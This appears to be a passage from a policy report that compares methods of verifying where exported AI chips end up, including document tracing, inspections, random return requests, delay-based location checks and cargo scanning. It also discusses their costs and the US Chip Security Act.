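Avellar and Grunewald rate each method on how well it would detect violations by three kinds of adversary: state-linked organizations with ample resources, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers who mainly supply unauthorized customers. A "high" rating means that all three would find the method difficult to evade, and a "low" rating means that a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. The ratings are the authors' judgments, and nobody has tested the methods against real smugglers.

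In document tracing, an auditor uses contracts, transport records and warehouse logs to follow a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final facility. Besides forgery, the main difficulty is resale. A few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world, and once a foreign company owns the chips, US auditors may need its government's help to see the records. Avellar and Grunewald therefore consider the method most practical for checking direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries.

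An on-site inspector compares serial numbers with the declared inventory and can check that the machines work. Inspections take a lot of labor, and the inspector needs a reliable record of what should be there. Inspectors can also be deceived. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm while inspectors looked at dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who represents the company. Video inspections cost less, but a company could stage the scene or generate the video with AI.

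Under a random return request, the owner has to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. If 10 percent of the chips in a large stock had disappeared, 20 random requests would have an 88 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. The burden on data centers should be small, because they already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 GPUs that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. But the method requires a central registry of owners and serial numbers, which doesn't yet exist, and embassy staff who can recognize a replica or a chip with a false number.

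Location checks based on signal delay can limit how far away a chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip's signed reply reaches a reference server 2 milliseconds after the server sent its question, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers from that server. According to Avellar and Grunewald, developers have built a basic version for NVIDIA's H100, and NVIDIA is working on its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Someone who controlled a reference server could falsify its measurements, and unusual network routes can also distort the delay.

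| Check | Effectiveness rating | Stated cost | What a cargo scan would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Low | None | Physical evidence of whether the goods fit the papers |
| Video inspection or walkthrough | Medium | None | A check of the goods before they reach the site |
| On-site inspection | High | None, but described as costly | Earlier warning and a clue to where a loss occurred |
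| Random return requests | High | None | Earlier warning |
| Delay-based location checks | High | Under $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | Coverage before the chips have power |

### What the same money would buy

Two scans of the eight-server crate would cost $218 (about $3.40 per accelerator) at the earlier figure of $109 per high-energy inspection. The servers would be worth about $3.3 million at October's Kuala Lumpur price. A scanner that stands idle most of the day would cost more per crate. For example, a $4.1 million portal that scanned 2,000 crates a year for five years would cost $410 per crate for the installation alone.

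The yearly budget for the delay-based network would pay for 23,000 to 115,000 scans. At two scans per eight-server crate, that would cover 0.7 to 3.7 million accelerators on one journey, whereas the network could check connected chips repeatedly for as long as they ran. Delay-based checks are therefore better value after installation, while scans cover the days or weeks before it.

A scan adds the most when combined with document tracing, because a forger whose papers all agree would still have to make the cargo match them. If the forgery is consistent, spending the same $218 on a closer reading of the papers might reveal nothing new.

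The choice between scanning and on-site inspection depends on the size of the customer. If a visit cost $10,000 (an invented figure), the same money would pay to scan 46 crates, holding 368 servers, twice each. The visit is probably better for a data center with thousands of servers, since the inspector can sample the whole stock and test whether it works. Scanning is much cheaper for a customer who receives one or two crates. Scans add the least to random returns, because the owner already has to produce the actual chip, so the money would be better spent on the registry than on scans.

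### Chip tracking in proposals for international agreements

An international agreement is harder to verify than an export license, because the government that receives a shipment may be the one breaking the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes such an adversary, with the resources of a state. It proposes first locating the chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories that make them, and then keeping them under observation.

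Inspectors could count chips in data centers and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could begin immediately but requires physical access. Alternatively, the chips could report their own location, through either built-in functions or a second processor added to existing hardware, and might reveal only the general area. Both methods depend on the supply chain, because counting declared chips achieves little if others are smuggled in, and location reports are reliable only if every chip leaves the factory with a working, tamper-resistant mechanism.

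Other proposals cover the journey in more detail. Baker's limit on time in transit, Koopmanschap and Barten's tracking from fabrication to installation, and the other measures described earlier together amount to a chain of custody, a continuous record of who holds each chip. None of the proposals appears to include cargo scanning, although the INF Treaty's right to image missile canisters is an obvious model for it.

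A time limit could do part of a scanner's work. If every chip had to attest from its declared data center within 14 days of leaving the factory, inspectors would know about any missing shipment after two weeks at most. A scan halfway through the journey might give them a week's advantage, which could decide whether they find the goods before they cross another border. (The 14 days are an invented figure.)

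### The US Chip Security Act

As of December 9, 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to a final vote in Congress but had not become law. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require security mechanisms for advanced chips sent abroad. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

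Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The text that House Republicans released on December 8 contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Chip Security Act is one of the three chip laws in the package (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026, in Swedish). The House Rules Committee was due to consider the text on December 9, before votes in both chambers.

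The March version left the choice of mechanism largely to the Commerce Department. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. All three concern chips that have already arrived. The definition also covers physical security mechanisms in general, which might include seals, but the reported options do not include cargo scanning.

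Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random. A company that knows the audit date could prepare the site, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. Rehman, who has no legal training, also thinks the deadline of one year after enactment is too long.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement them. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account.

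Shepardson and Freifeld cite a former White House official who says the defense bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. That ban would give inspectors even more reason to distinguish a B200 server from an H200 server, and attestation is much better suited to that than a scan.

### Scanners or registries and inspectors

The best argument for scanners is that they test the cargo itself during the part of the journey when chips can't be checked by powering them on. They don't depend on the buyer's cooperation or accurate paperwork, and they can reveal undeclared goods, whereas registries and inspectors work mainly with declared stock. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA's early reliance on routine inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. A scanner is also cheap compared with the goods, since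 installing one portal costs about as much as a single rack of 72 accelerators.

The known cases are stronger evidence for registries and inspectors than for scans. Of the $670 million of hardware in the Hsu and Super Micro cases, only Hsu's share, about a quarter, is known to have left the United States under a false description. For the Super Micro servers, random return requests or surprise inspections would have been more likely to work than a scan at export, if inspectors tested the servers and didn't rely on their labels.

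Avellar and Grunewald describe the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully make up the shortfall. Assuming an inspector costs $200,000 a year including travel, the price of one portal would pay for 20 inspectors for a year. Accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but the United States does not yet have a system for accrediting them.

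A registry should come first, because random returns require one and it makes scans of declared goods more useful. The registry's weak point is resale abroad, where Avellar and Grunewald expect that some governments and companies may not cooperate. Seals and scales are cheap enough to add early. Buying scanners specifically for accelerators is harder to justify while nobody knows how often they would detect a substitution or raise a false alarm.

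Inspectors could measure the false positive rate by scanning 500 genuine crates before and after a normal journey, which would cost only about $109,000 at the earlier price per scan. If none of these untouched crates raised an alarm, the false positive rate for similar shipments would be below about 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Inspectors could also replace the contents of other crates between the two scans to measure how many substitutions the comparison catches.
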